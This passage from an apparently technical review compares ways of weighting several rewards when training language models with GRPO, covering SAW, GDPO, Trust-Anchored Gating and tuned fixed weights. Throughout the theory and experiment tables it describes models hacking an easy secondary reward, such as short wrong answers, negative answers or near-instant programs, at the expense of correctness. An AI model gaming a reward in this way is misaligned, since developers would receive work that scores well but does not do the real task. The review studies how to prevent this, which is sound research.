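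The ratio is also unstable when the success rate is near zero. In a batch of 2,048 responses, a single success gives a coefficient of variation of 45, but no successes give 0. SAW computes its weights from the current batch alone, without smoothing, so an objective that the model almost never achieves can take nearly all the weight in one batch and none in the next.

### When the lagging objective matters less

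In the training run that motivated SAW, He and colleagues taught models to call software tools, with a 0-or-1 reward for format and a correctness reward from −3 to 3 for choosing the right tools and settings. Correctness rose quickly and levelled off around steps 25 to 30. Format stayed near zero during that rise and improved only later. This differs from the usual picture, in which a hard, important objective falls behind an easy one. Because format lagged, SAW moved weight toward it, and the format reward reached its plateau sooner.

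The format reward may have lagged partly because of its scale. The correctness reward has a range six times as wide, so it could easily dominate an equally weighted sum. If it did, SAW was partly correcting for poorly chosen reward scales, and the order in which the rewards improved is weak evidence of which was harder to learn.

He and colleagues tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark of how well models call tools. The gradient-based method in their comparison comes from Lu and colleagues.

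| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B: accuracy | Qwen2.5-3B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.25% | 34.57% |
| GRPO, equal weights | 32.55% | 36.27% |
| GRPO, gradient-based weights | 33.41% | 35.60% |
| GRPO, SAW | 33.53% | 36.35% |
| GDPO, equal weights | 33.82% | 35.58% |
| GDPO, gradient-based weights | 33.93% | 36.43% |
| GDPO, SAW | 34.02% | 36.62% |

SAW improved on equal weights in all four comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points. Each figure averages four evaluations, which reduces the noise in testing but does not capture variation between training runs. SAW's clearer advantage over gradient-based weights is speed. It added less than 3% to the time per training step, compared with 159% to 189% for gradient-based weights.

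Moving weight to format did not reduce accuracy here, probably because the correctness reward had already levelled off. But the models still failed about two thirds of the benchmark, which includes harder multi-turn tasks. A reward's low relative spread can mean that the model has learned all it can from that reward, even if it is still far from meeting the developers' actual objective.

He and colleagues also trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, using a Gemini model to score the summaries out of 10 for quality and conciseness. With GRPO, SAW raised the quality score from 8.71 to 9.15 and conciseness from 9.49 to 9.65. The same Gemini model scored the summaries in training and testing, so this experiment cannot show whether the trained model exploited the scorer either.

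SAW has the same difficulty with the zero point as the loss-based rules. The coefficient of variation only makes sense if the mean is positive, so He and colleagues add 3 to the correctness reward to make it run from 0 to 6. They say this compresses the ratios and preserves their order, but the order can change. If correctness averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1, its ratio is 0.50 before the shift and 0.20 after it. A format reward with a 90% success rate has a ratio of 0.33, so the shift changes which reward gets more weight. For reward models without known limits, the paper suggests subtracting the lowest score in the batch, which would make the weights depend on the single worst response.

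### Weighting by the room left to improve

A more direct approach is to measure how far each reward is from its maximum. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) standardise each reward separately, as GDPO does, and then multiply the result by (1 − s)^γ. Here s is the reward's batch average as a fraction of its possible range, and γ controls how strongly the weights favour rewards that are far from their maximum. Setting γ = 0 gives GDPO.

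This can make training discourage a response it would otherwise have reinforced. In the earlier group of four responses, standardising the rewards separately gave each short wrong answer +0.42 (+1 for brevity and −0.58 for correctness). If brevity averages 0.60 over the batch and correctness 0.18, the multipliers at γ = 1 are 0.40 and 0.82. The short wrong answers then get −0.07, and the correct answer gets +1.02. With γ below 0.77, training would still reinforce the short wrong answers.

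The method also reduces the problem of groups with no correct answers. It rescales advantages over the whole batch instead of within each group, so a small weight on brevity still produces small updates compared with those from groups that contain correct answers. AMRP with GRPO loses that difference because it normalises each group separately.

Wang and colleagues report higher correctness than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons in mathematics tests with two or three rewards, with gains of up to 5% on the 2024 AIME problems. They trained each of these models once. Their theory does not guarantee that the objectives losing weight will keep their gains, because an update that improves one objective can damage another.

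They also caution that training may not be able to close the gap to a reward's maximum. If a model can solve only 40% of the problems, correctness will indefinitely seem to have 60% of its range left and will keep a high weight. *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a model to judge other models' outputs, instead adjusts each weight according to the gap between the average reward and a target. It reports better results than with fixed weights. For the model that can solve only 40% of the problems, a developer could set the correctness target at 0.4, but would first have to know how high the score can go without the model exploiting the reward.

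## The view that one objective must be given priority outright

Some researchers argue that reweighting cannot solve the problem, because the model still gets some reward for meeting only the easy objective. They would rank the objectives instead, so that a response gains nothing from being short or fast unless it is also correct. Li and colleagues make the fullest case for ranking. They prove that equal treatment fails in a simple model and report experiments on language models of 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. Their evidence for ranking is strong when the top objective has a reliable check. It is less direct evidence about adaptive weights, because neither the proof nor the experiments cover GradNorm, dynamic weight averaging or AMRP.

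### A model with two pass/fail rewards

The proof concerns a single prompt and two rewards, each 0 or 1. The primary reward stands for what matters most, such as correctness, and the secondary reward for something like brevity. The policy can do nothing useful, which earns neither reward, or choose one of two other actions:

- A guess always earns the secondary reward, and with probability η it also earns the primary.
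- A worked solution earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns the primary alone with probability ρ and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

Li and colleagues call η the compatibility of the rewards. When η = 0, no response can earn both rewards. They call ρ the primary success rate, which is low when the task is hard.

The main example sets η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9 and assumes that the true objective weights the primary at 0.9 and the secondary at 0.1.

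| | Guess | Worked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of earning the primary reward | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Chance of earning the secondary reward | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Average of the equally weighted sum | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Average true reward | 0.19 | 0.83 |

The solution is worth more than four times as much as the guess, but the equal sum ranks the guess slightly higher. In general, the guess scores higher by (1 − η)(1 − ρ) times the reward for a single success. This difference is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1, so even a solution that works 99% of the time scores lower than a guess that always gets the easy reward.

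The theorem extends this to every symmetric rule that gives a higher reward for one success than for none, and at least as high a reward for two as for one. Under any such rule, GRPO's average update drives the probability of guessing toward 1, whatever the starting policy. Standardising the rewards does not prevent this, because a response's advantage never falls when its own reward rises and the other responses in the group stay the same. The action with the better rewards therefore also gets the higher average advantage.

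The policy in the example starts with a 45% chance of a worked solution and a 5% chance of a guess. Training first makes the solution more likely, because it beats doing nothing. Only later does training shift to the guess, which reaches 99% after about 10,000 updates. The shift can take far longer, about a million updates with η = 0.8, ρ = 0.5 and a policy that rarely guesses at first. The theorem therefore describes where training ends up if it continues indefinitely, and a real run may stop well before that.

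This result depends heavily on two assumptions. First, the guess earns its reward every time. With η = 0, a guess that succeeded only 80% of the time would lose to a solution that worked 90% of the time. Second, the developers value the primary objective more. If their true weights are w_P and w_A, the outcome counts as reward hacking only when ρw_P is larger than w_A. Developers who valued brevity and correctness equally would have to accept the guess as the better policy.

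The proof also covers Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, but not MO-GRPO, which standardises each reward separately. In numerical tests of the same model, MO-GRPO converges on the guess at η = 0.1 but stays with the worked solution at η = 0.2.

### Why a small weight may not help

Unequal weights break the symmetry, so the theorem no longer applies. In the example, the worked solution has the higher average reward when the secondary weight is below 0.9 times the primary weight. But GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel a small weight, as it did in the earlier group of four.

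If none of the eight responses in a group is correct and two are short, the two short ones get a reward of w, the weight on brevity, and the other six get 0. The mean reward is w/4 and the standard deviation is about 0.43w, so each short response gets an advantage of (w − w/4)/(0.43w), or about 1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58. The weight cancels, so the advantages are the same for w = 0.5 and w = 0.001.

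A single correct answer in the group restores the effect of the weights, so the danger comes from groups with no correct answer, which are common on hard problems. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all eight fail is (1 − p)⁸, which is 0.4% when p is 50% and 43% when p is 10%. The untrained Qwen3-1.7B in Li and colleagues' tests solved 6.8% of problems per attempt, which implies that at least 57% of groups of eight would contain no correct answer.

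Li and colleagues calculated how large the secondary weight can be, relative to the primary weight, before training settles on the guess. These figures are for incompatible rewards (η = 0) and groups of eight:

| Success rate ρ | GRPO, starting mostly with solutions | GRPO, starting mostly with guesses | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Any ratio below 1 | Any ratio below 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
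| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | None found | 0.30 |

"None found" means that even a ratio of 0.001 failed. With ρ = 0.2 and a ratio of 0.001, GRPO settled on the guess from both starting points. A training set usually mixes easy and hard problems, so a single weight would have to be safe for the hardest ones.

The last column suggests a simple alternative, which is to drop the division. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 are then safe whenever ρ is above 0.11. Li and colleagues did not test this combination on language models, where they ran Dr. GRPO only with equal weights. Dropping the division can also hurt training. In the tool-calling experiments of *GDPO*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without it never learned the required format, while ordinary GRPO reached 76% correct format. As in the SAW experiments, the correctness reward had a much wider range than the format reward. GRPO's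 division probably helped by enlarging the format signal in groups where correctness did not vary, just as it enlarges the brevity signal in the mathematics example.

The cancelling also occurs when every response succeeds. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on 30 competition problems without reference answers. They rewarded responses that agreed with the group's most common answer, and adjusted those rewards by up to 0.05 based on statistical features of the reasoning. When all responses agree, only the adjustment varies, and its weight of 0.1 approximately cancels. The best version still raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by about 2 percentage points over training without the adjustment, so a cancelled weight is not always harmful.

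AMRP's small weights cancel in the same way. Li and colleagues do not make this claim, but the weights should also cancel under any adaptive rule that multiplies the raw rewards before GRPO standardises the total. A weight that multiplies an already standardised reward keeps its effect, so a weight of 0.1 would reduce 1.73 to 0.17. GradNorm, uncertainty weighting and dynamic weight averaging could work either way, depending on whether the developer applies the weights before or after standardisation.

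### Crediting brevity only when the answer is correct

Li and colleagues' remedy is Trust-Anchored Gating, or TAG. For a primary reward R_P and a secondary reward R_A, it trains on

R = R_P(1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ)

where λ sets the size of the bonus for earning both. With λ = 1, a wrong answer gets 0 whatever its length, a correct long answer gets 0.5 and a correct short answer gets 1. A group with no correct answer has no spread in its rewards, so it produces no update. In the four-response group used earlier, the correct long answer gets +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each.

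A second theorem shows that TAG reverses the outcome in the two-reward model. For any positive λ, GRPO's average update converges on the worked solution from any starting policy that gives each action some probability. This requires only that η is below 1 and ρ is above 0.

Correct answers need to earn credit even when they are long. Li and colleagues also tested a rule that gives credit only when a response earns both rewards. Like TAG, this rule gives no credit to short wrong answers, but it also gives none to correct long ones, so the model has no incentive to solve problems that it cannot yet solve briefly. Its results were much worse than TAG's in all four mathematics settings.

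### Choosing the primary reward

TAG requires one reward to be primary. A developer could choose it, but Li and colleagues propose a test that doesn't depend on what the rewards mean. They briefly train the original model on each reward alone, measure how far each copy has moved from the original, and give priority to the reward that moved the model least. They reason that an exploit usually leads a model into behaviour it would almost never have produced before.

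The measure is the reverse KL divergence per token, which averages the logarithm of how much more likely the trained copy is than the original model to write each token. It is computed on the trained copy's text because the original model's text would rarely contain the exploit. On Qwen3-4B, the original model's text gave 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness, so brevity would have been given priority. The trained copies' text gave 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness, so correctness is given priority.

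In eight combinations of model and task, the secondary reward moved the model 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did, so the test gave priority to correctness every time. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small movement does not prove that a reward is valid. A reward that the original model already earns on nearly every response, such as a simple format check, would hardly move the model and could be given priority for that reason.

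Rare behaviour is also an incomplete explanation. One secondary reward went to programs that exited almost immediately, and the untrained 1.7B model already wrote such programs 64% of the time. The particular programs that training produced may still have been unusual.

### Results on mathematics

Li and colleagues ran two kinds of mathematics experiment. One used the brevity reward described at the start of the report. The other rewarded any negative final answer, imitating a flaw in an automatic grader. The correct answer was negative for only about 5% of problems, so this reward nearly always conflicted with the reward for correctness. The figures are the percentage of about 1,500 held-out problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

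| Training | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative answers | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 48.1 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Equal weights | 13.8 | 2.6 | 22.0 | 4.1 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2 | 4.0 | 21.3 | 61.6 |
| Only joint success rewarded | 14.2 | 38.7 | 21.9 | 5.1 |
| MO-GRPO | 15.1 | 3.3 | 21.7 | 2.1 |
| TAG | 45.3 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 63.2 |

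Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked in one case, the 4B model with the reward for negative answers, but failed on the smaller model with the same rewards. Li and colleagues tried secondary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model, and in every run nearly all the answers eventually became negative. Lower weights only delayed this, though none was below 0.1. The larger model may have avoided this because it learned to solve problems sooner, leaving fewer groups without a correct answer, but the paper does not report how often such groups occurred.

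With the brevity reward, TAG shortened responses by 33% on the 1.7B model and 44% on the 4B model compared with training on correctness alone, but the models solved 2.8 and 5.3 percentage points fewer problems, respectively. The gate removes the reward for short wrong answers, yet 39% of the 1.7B model's responses were both short and wrong with TAG, compared with 7% after training on correctness alone. The brevity learned from correct answers carries over to problems that need more work.

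These tests were unusually harsh because generation stopped at 512 tokens. The untrained models' responses averaged 479 and 497 tokens, so many were probably cut off before reaching an answer. That lowers the initial success rate and makes groups without a correct answer more common.

Equal weights did less damage in some of the other brevity tests. With equal weights, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model limited to 4,096 tokens briefly gave only bare answers, then recovered and ended at 57.9% accuracy per attempt, compared with 66.3% for TAG and 70.8% for training on correctness alone. Two Llama models started with about 50% accuracy on an easier set of problems. Several methods that treat the rewards alike kept their accuracy at 55% to 62%, while others fell below 30%. TAG reached 65.7% and 62.7%, well below the 76.6% from training on correctness alone.

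With equal weights, the reward for negative answers still severely reduced accuracy on all three of these models, to 4.4% for the 30B model and between 6% and 7% for the Llama models. TAG matched or slightly exceeded the accuracy of training on correctness alone. The case for outright priority is therefore strongest when the secondary reward conflicts with the primary on most problems.

### Results on programming

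The programming experiments used unit tests as the primary reward. One secondary reward paid for programs that finished within 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs can do. Another paid for finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program managed. These are again the percentages of problems solved, estimated for four attempts:

| Training | 1.7B, 60 ms | 1.7B, 3 ms | 4B, 60 ms | 4B, 3 ms |
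|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 17.6 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| Correctness only | 32.5 | 32.5 | 59.3 | 59.3 |
| Equal weights | 9.6 | 0.0 | 35.0 | 10.8 |
| MO-GRPO | 14.8 | 1.6 | 37.2 | 12.3 |
| TAG | 35.5 | 33.5 | 59.5 | 58.5 |

Equal weights and MO-GRPO left both models worse at programming than before training. TAG did about as well as training on correctness alone, and its small leads could be chance, since there were only 185 test problems. Its programs were also somewhat faster in the 60-millisecond setting, where the average running time fell from 359 to 307 milliseconds on the smaller model. The programming tests did not include weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

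### GDPO and conditioned rewards

The *GDPO* paper, published in January 2026, had already used a similar gate. Its main proposal is to standardise each reward separately, which keeps different combinations of rewards distinct. In a group of two responses where one earns no reward, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one reward or two, while GDPO gives it twice the advantage for earning both.

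GDPO applies the developer's weights after this step:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₖAₖ

where each Aᵢ is a reward's own standardised advantage. A small weight therefore stays small in a group with no correct answer. The batch-wide rescaling that follows would undo this only if nearly every group in the batch lacked a correct answer.

Even so, the paper found that weights had little effect when one reward was much easier to earn than the other. In its experiment, DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, was trained on correctness and on keeping responses within 4,000 tokens. Halving the weight on length barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit.

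The paper got better results by conditioning the length reward on correctness, so that a response receives it only if it is both correct and within the limit. The next table shows accuracy on AIME and the share of responses over the limit. The untrained model scored 55.4% and exceeded the limit 85.6% of the time.

| Weight on length | GRPO, plain | GDPO, plain | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
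|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

With the plain length reward, all eight versions scored below the untrained model on AIME. With the conditioned reward and GDPO, all four versions scored above it, although more of their responses broke the length limit. A 3-point difference on AIME is about one problem. Changing the weight had a clearer effect on length once the reward was conditioned.

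Scores did not collapse here, even with the plain reward. Those versions averaged between 67.8% and 69.3% over five sets of mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the untrained model. A limit of 4,000 tokens leaves room to work out most problems, whereas Li and colleagues' limit of 200 tokens often does not. So an easy reward can dominate training without ruining performance on the harder objective, provided the two are compatible enough.

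TAG's gate is the same idea in a different form. Multiplying out its formula gives (R_P + λR_P·R_A)/(1 + λ), which is correctness plus a conditioned secondary reward with weight λ, scaled by 1/(1 + λ). That common factor has no effect in GRPO, so the two formulations train the model identically. TAG adds the proof and the test for choosing the primary reward.

### Where a gate can fail

A gate does not always prevent collapse. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with a brevity bonus that only correct answers could earn. In one run, training lowered accuracy on a standard benchmark from 88.8% to 84.4% and shortened responses by 59%. In another run that differed only in its random seed, accuracy fell to 59.6%.

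Their bonus grows continuously as responses get shorter. When every response in a group is correct, their rewards differ only because of length, and GRPO turns even small differences in length into full-sized advantages. A bonus with a fixed threshold, like the one in Li and colleagues' tests, stops rewarding further cuts once all the responses are below the threshold. That may explain why TAG did not collapse in the same way.

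Lee and colleagues also tested a length term for wrong answers. All three runs that included it collapsed, even with a weight of 0.01. They conclude that such a term makes collapse almost inevitable, but one of the two runs without it also collapsed, so the evidence is limited. Their printed formula would also penalise short wrong answers more than long ones, although their analysis assumes the opposite. They argue that pass/fail length rewards are stable even when wrong answers can earn them. Li and colleagues' brevity experiments contradict this, since a pass/fail reward reduced responses to 9 tokens.

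Priority can take a softer form when correctness is a matter of degree. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a search agent whose main reward is F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well an answer matches the reference. The reward function multiplies the secondary rewards by F1 × σ(F1), where σ is the logistic function. This factor is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at F1 = 0.5 and 0.73 at F1 = 1, so a half-right answer still earns part of the secondary rewards. The account describes this as the fix that worked.

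Another approach recalculates a penalty for each group of responses. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models for creative writing with a learned reward for quality and a check that the text met the user's requirements, such as a word limit. Their method lowers the scores of all responses that break a requirement by just enough to guarantee them a negative advantage. In their example, three responses score 8, 8 and 3 for quality, and one of the 8s breaks a requirement. Subtracting 4 from its score puts that response below the new mean of 5, so training discourages it. The method discards groups in which every response breaks a requirement.

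On Qwen2.5-32B, Liao and colleagues compared this with averaging the two rewards equally. Their method raised the writing score from 7.13 to 7.93 and accuracy on an instruction-following test from 84.0% to 86.7%. Without an extra step that filters out uninformative groups, it scored 7.34 and 87.1%, so most of the gain in writing quality came with the filtering. A different model judged the writing in the tests, which makes the result more credible than a higher training score would be. But this form of priority only prevents a high quality score from making up for a failed requirement. Among responses that meet the requirements, the model can still exploit the learned quality reward.

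The harder case is a primary reward that can itself be exploited. Li and colleagues used reference answers and unit tests, which are fairly reliable checks. If a learned reward model replaced these checks, an exploit that raised the reward model's score would also unlock the secondary rewards.

TAG's formula also assumes that the primary reward has a meaningful zero. Suppose a reward model scores two equally good responses at −2, and only one of them is short. With λ = 1, the formula gives the short response −2 and the long one −1, so training would favour the long one. If the score were +2, training would favour the short one. A developer could instead require a minimum score, as the general form of GDPO's conditioning does, but would then have to choose that minimum.

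### What this means for adaptive weights

The theorem about symmetric aggregation assumes a fixed rule that depends only on the current response's rewards, so it does not cover AMRP, whose weights also depend on the rewards' histories. AMRP uses the same formula for every reward, and swapping two rewards along with their histories would not change the result. But at a given step it may weight correctness much more than brevity, so a response that earns only the correctness reward scores higher than one that earns only the brevity reward. For the same reason, the theorem does not cover GradNorm, dynamic weight averaging or uncertainty weighting.

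The two-reward model can still give a rough idea of how such rules would behave. This calculation is an inference that ignores GRPO's standardisation and uses the earlier values of η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9. A slow-favouring rule might weight each reward by the inverse of its average score. When the policy mostly guesses, the primary score is low, so the rule raises the primary reward's weight and pushes the policy toward worked solutions. When the policy mostly produces solutions, the secondary score is low and the rule pushes it back toward guessing. These effects balance when the policy guesses about half the time, giving a true reward of about 0.51, which is better than the 0.19 from always guessing but well below the 0.83 from always working the problem out.

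A fast-favouring rule would tend to keep whichever action was already ahead. A version that weighted each reward by the inverse of its failure rate, as uncertainty weighting roughly does, would protect the worked solution if training started where Li and colleagues' does, with the primary score higher. If guesses dominated at the start, it would lock in the guess. Neither kind of rule takes into account which objective matters more.

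Li and colleagues tested one method with a changing weight, a form of constrained training that reduces the secondary weight to zero soon after more than half the responses earn the secondary reward. It collapsed in all four settings in the mathematics table, possibly because the model had already stopped producing the worked solutions it needed to learn from. This does not show that AMRP would also fail, because AMRP adjusts its weights from the start of training and in response to both rewards. The paper appeared in October 2026, and independent researchers have not yet replicated its experiments or extended them to the main adaptive rules.

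Priority and adaptive weights can also work together. Lee and colleagues' method gives the brevity bonus only for correct answers and reduces the bonus's weight when accuracy drops. It shortened responses on their main benchmark by 62% while keeping accuracy close to the original model's. The developer decides in advance that correctness comes first, and the adaptive rule only sets how strongly brevity is rewarded.

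## The view that tuned fixed weights do as well

Sceptics of adaptive weighting argue that developers lose nothing by fixing the weights in advance. Their evidence comes mostly from experiments with true labels, where adaptive methods seldom beat well-tuned fixed weights. If the same is true for rewards, adapting the weights to gameable scores adds risk for little benefit. Two papers from 2022 made this argument, and later comparisons have partly revised it.

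### Equal weights with ordinary regularisation

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, 2022) compared equal weights with specialised methods that rescale or edit each task's gradient, or draw the weights at random. They gave every method the usual protections against overfitting: dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), a penalty on large parameters, and early stopping. On CelebA, a set of 200,000 face photographs, they tried three penalty strengths for each method.

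Training with equal weights gave 90.9% accuracy on the 40 CelebA attributes, and the other methods gave between 90.2% and 91.0%. Weights drawn at random at every step had the highest average by a tiny margin, though they use no information about progress. PCGrad, a method that removes conflicts between gradients, took about 35 times as long per epoch as equal weights. No method clearly beat equal weights on two other image benchmarks either.

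The paper also includes reinforcement learning experiments, in which a simulated robot arm had to learn 10 or 50 tasks such as opening a door. Kurin and colleagues stabilised training with a larger store of past experience and better scaling of the rewards. With these changes, no specialised method had a significantly higher success rate than equal weights. A run on 50 tasks took about 15 hours with equal weights and more than a week with three of the other methods. A fourth method, IMTL, crashed in every run, possibly because nothing limits the size of its weights. But each reward belonged to a separate task, so the robot could not earn one reward by giving up another in the same attempt.

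Kurin and colleagues suggest that specialised methods looked better in earlier work partly because they act as regularisers. When Kurin and colleagues removed the protections against overfitting on CelebA, equal weights began to overfit sooner than the other methods, but still matched them if training was stopped early. They did not test GradNorm, uncertainty weighting or dynamic weight averaging. For rules of the last two kinds, they cite a survey by Vandenhende and colleagues, which found tuned fixed weights competitive.

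### A full sweep of fixed weights

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tested GradNorm in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*. They trained networks to translate English into two languages at once: French and Chinese, French and German, or French and Romanian. For each pair, they trained 54 models with fixed weights, using every combination of nine weightings and six learning rates. They ran GradNorm with the same learning rates and six values of α.

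These runs trace a Pareto front, the set of trade-offs where neither language can improve without the other getting worse. With French and Chinese, GradNorm and the other adaptive methods all reached the same front as fixed weights, and in most runs their weights barely changed. With French and Romanian, a fixed 0.3/0.7 split did better than any adaptive method on new text in both languages. Romanian had only 610,000 training examples against 41 million for French, so avoiding overfitting mattered more than balance.

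The translation tests left little imbalance for adaptive rules to correct, because the two losses were of the same type and probably fell at similar rates. CityScapes was a harder test, since the segmentation loss was about ten times the depth loss. Fixed weights again formed the Pareto front, and the adaptive methods did significantly worse. Most of the best runs with fixed weights gave segmentation less than 0.2 of the weight, so Xin and colleagues disagree with Kurin and colleagues, who found equal weights good enough on the same dataset.

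They attribute earlier gains to poorly tuned baselines. Four earlier papers reported CelebA errors between 8.71% and 9.99% for fixed weights, and three reported errors between 8.44% and 10.08% for GradNorm. These differences are larger than most claimed improvements. Xin and colleagues simulated the common practice of trying only three widely spaced learning rates, and found that the choice of those three changed the result six to seven times as much as the random seed did.

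### Later comparisons

Gama and Grassi (2025) found in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* that equal weights fall behind on harder problems but good fixed weights do not. The next table gives the average percentage change relative to a separate network for each task (higher is better).

| Problem | Equal weights | Good fixed weights | Best adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify one digit, redraw another | −9.0 | −3.3 | −2.1 |
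| Street scenes, three tasks | −5.3 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Eleven properties of molecules | −135.7 | −53.7 | −53.6 |

Gama and Grassi got their fixed weights by running an adaptive method, taking a running average of its weights, and retraining with that average. The adaptive weights had settled to nearly constant values late in training, which may be why freezing them did so little harm. But on the molecules, fixed weights taken from the adaptive method's best learning rate did badly, with results between about −50% and −95%, and Gama and Grassi had to use weights from a lower learning rate.

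They also measured the cosine similarity between each task's gradient and the average gradient. Equal weights kept up where it was about 0.7 and fell behind where it was 0.45 or lower. If rewards follow the same pattern, the choice of weights should matter most when the rewards conflict.

Uncertainty weighting did worse than equal weights on the digits, averaging 13.7% below separate networks. Classification fell only 1.1% short, but redrawing fell 26.3% short. The labels were true, so a weighting rule can badly underweight one objective without any reward hacking.

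*Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning* is one of the few papers to compare two of the original rules directly with tuned fixed weights, and it tunes the learning rate separately for each method. The figures are the average percentage loss in performance relative to separate networks on Cityscapes, over five runs (lower is better).

| Weighting | SegNet | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
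|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 59.9 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Tuned fixed | 1.9 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| Dynamic weight averaging | 69.6 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Uncertainty weighting | 9.0 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

Fixed weights clearly performed best on SegNet, the older design. Uncertainty weighting performed slightly better on the two larger networks, although the fixed-weight results on ResNet-101 had a standard deviation of 4.7 points. Dynamic weight averaging stayed close to equal weights on the larger networks and did worse on SegNet, which is expected because it ignores the size of the losses. The best fixed weights were 0.02 for segmentation and 0.98 for depth, so most of the benefit came from correcting the scale of the losses.

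The size of an objective's loss can also be a poor guide to whether its weight needs correcting. In *D2ML* (2026), a paper on models for drug screening, one of three objectives made up 82.2% of the total loss but only 14.5% of the summed gradient norms. Weighting by the inverse of the loss cut that objective's share of the loss to 33.8%, although its influence on the shared network was already small.

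Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning*, offer another reason for disappointing results. Optimisers such as Adam use momentum, and each update is typically nine parts accumulated past gradient to one part new gradient, so a method that resolves conflicts at each step has only a small immediate effect. This can explain little about weights that change slowly, because at that setting a change of weights reaches half its effect within seven updates, a short delay in a run of thousands.

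### Trade-offs that a weighted sum cannot reach

Defenders of adaptive methods reply that fixed weights cannot reach every point on the Pareto front. Xin and colleagues state a theorem that each point can be reached with some set of fixed weights if every loss is a convex function of the parameters, but neural networks do not meet that condition.

Suppose a model can behave in only three ways, scoring (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.4, 0.4) on two rewards. The balanced option is on the Pareto front because neither of the others beats it on both rewards. But with weights that add up to 1, its weighted sum is 0.4 and one of the others always gets at least 0.5, so no fixed weights will select the balanced option.

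*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) describes a small linear network trained on three tasks, where no weighted sum of the losses can reach the most balanced optimum. It also shows that the problem disappears in a wide enough network, because the front shrinks to a single point that is best for every task, and any positive weights lead there. *Small Towers Make Big Differences* (2020) similarly argues that a large enough network can bring the training loss to zero on all tasks. Both results concern training loss in large networks, so trade-offs can remain on new data and in models too small for their data, such as the translation networks.

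A larger network cannot remove a conflict between the rewards themselves. A photograph has one correct depth map and one correct segmentation, so a model can get both right. But if a problem needs 500 tokens of working, a model of any size cannot solve it within a 200-token limit.

The convexity objection is weaker for rewards, for a different reason. A language model chooses its responses at random, so it can mix behaviours. If it chooses (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half, it averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the balanced option above. Fixed weights still would not hold the model at that mixture, because with equal weights the mixture scores the same as either extreme. But developers who value the rewards in fixed proportions need no other trade-off, since a weighted sum in those proportions already ranks behaviours correctly. Points that fixed weights cannot reach matter when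 the goal has another form, such as maximising brevity while keeping accuracy above 60%.

### The cost of tuning

A stronger objection is that finding the weights takes a lot of compute. With three tasks and steps of 0.1 there are 36 combinations, and *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning* needed 108 runs to test them at three learning rates. Only three of those runs beat separate networks. Xin and colleagues call their own grid search computationally prohibitive, and Gama and Grassi conclude that adaptive methods that need little compute have made grid search unattractive. *Keeping Score* (2026), which sets one weight from a ratio of gradient norms, warns that a grid search can cancel the savings expected from the extra loss.

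Each run takes more compute on a larger network, but in the Cityscapes results above a poor choice of weights did much less damage on the larger networks, so a coarse search may be enough when the labels are true. Developers can also search with less compute. *AutoScale* (2025) proposes finding fixed weights within a single training run, and averaging the weights from an adaptive run takes one extra run.

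Adaptive rules need tuning too. *USCNet* (2026), a paper on classifying kidney stones from medical images, reports significant gains over fixed weights with an adaptive rule, but the rule's developers had also tuned its threshold.

### When the rewards can be gamed

If adaptation adds little with true labels, the case for using it with gameable rewards is weak. A fixed weight also has the advantage that it does not rise when a model finds an exploit. In Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiments, scaling factors measured once before training did nearly as well as MO-GRPO, which supports the sceptics.

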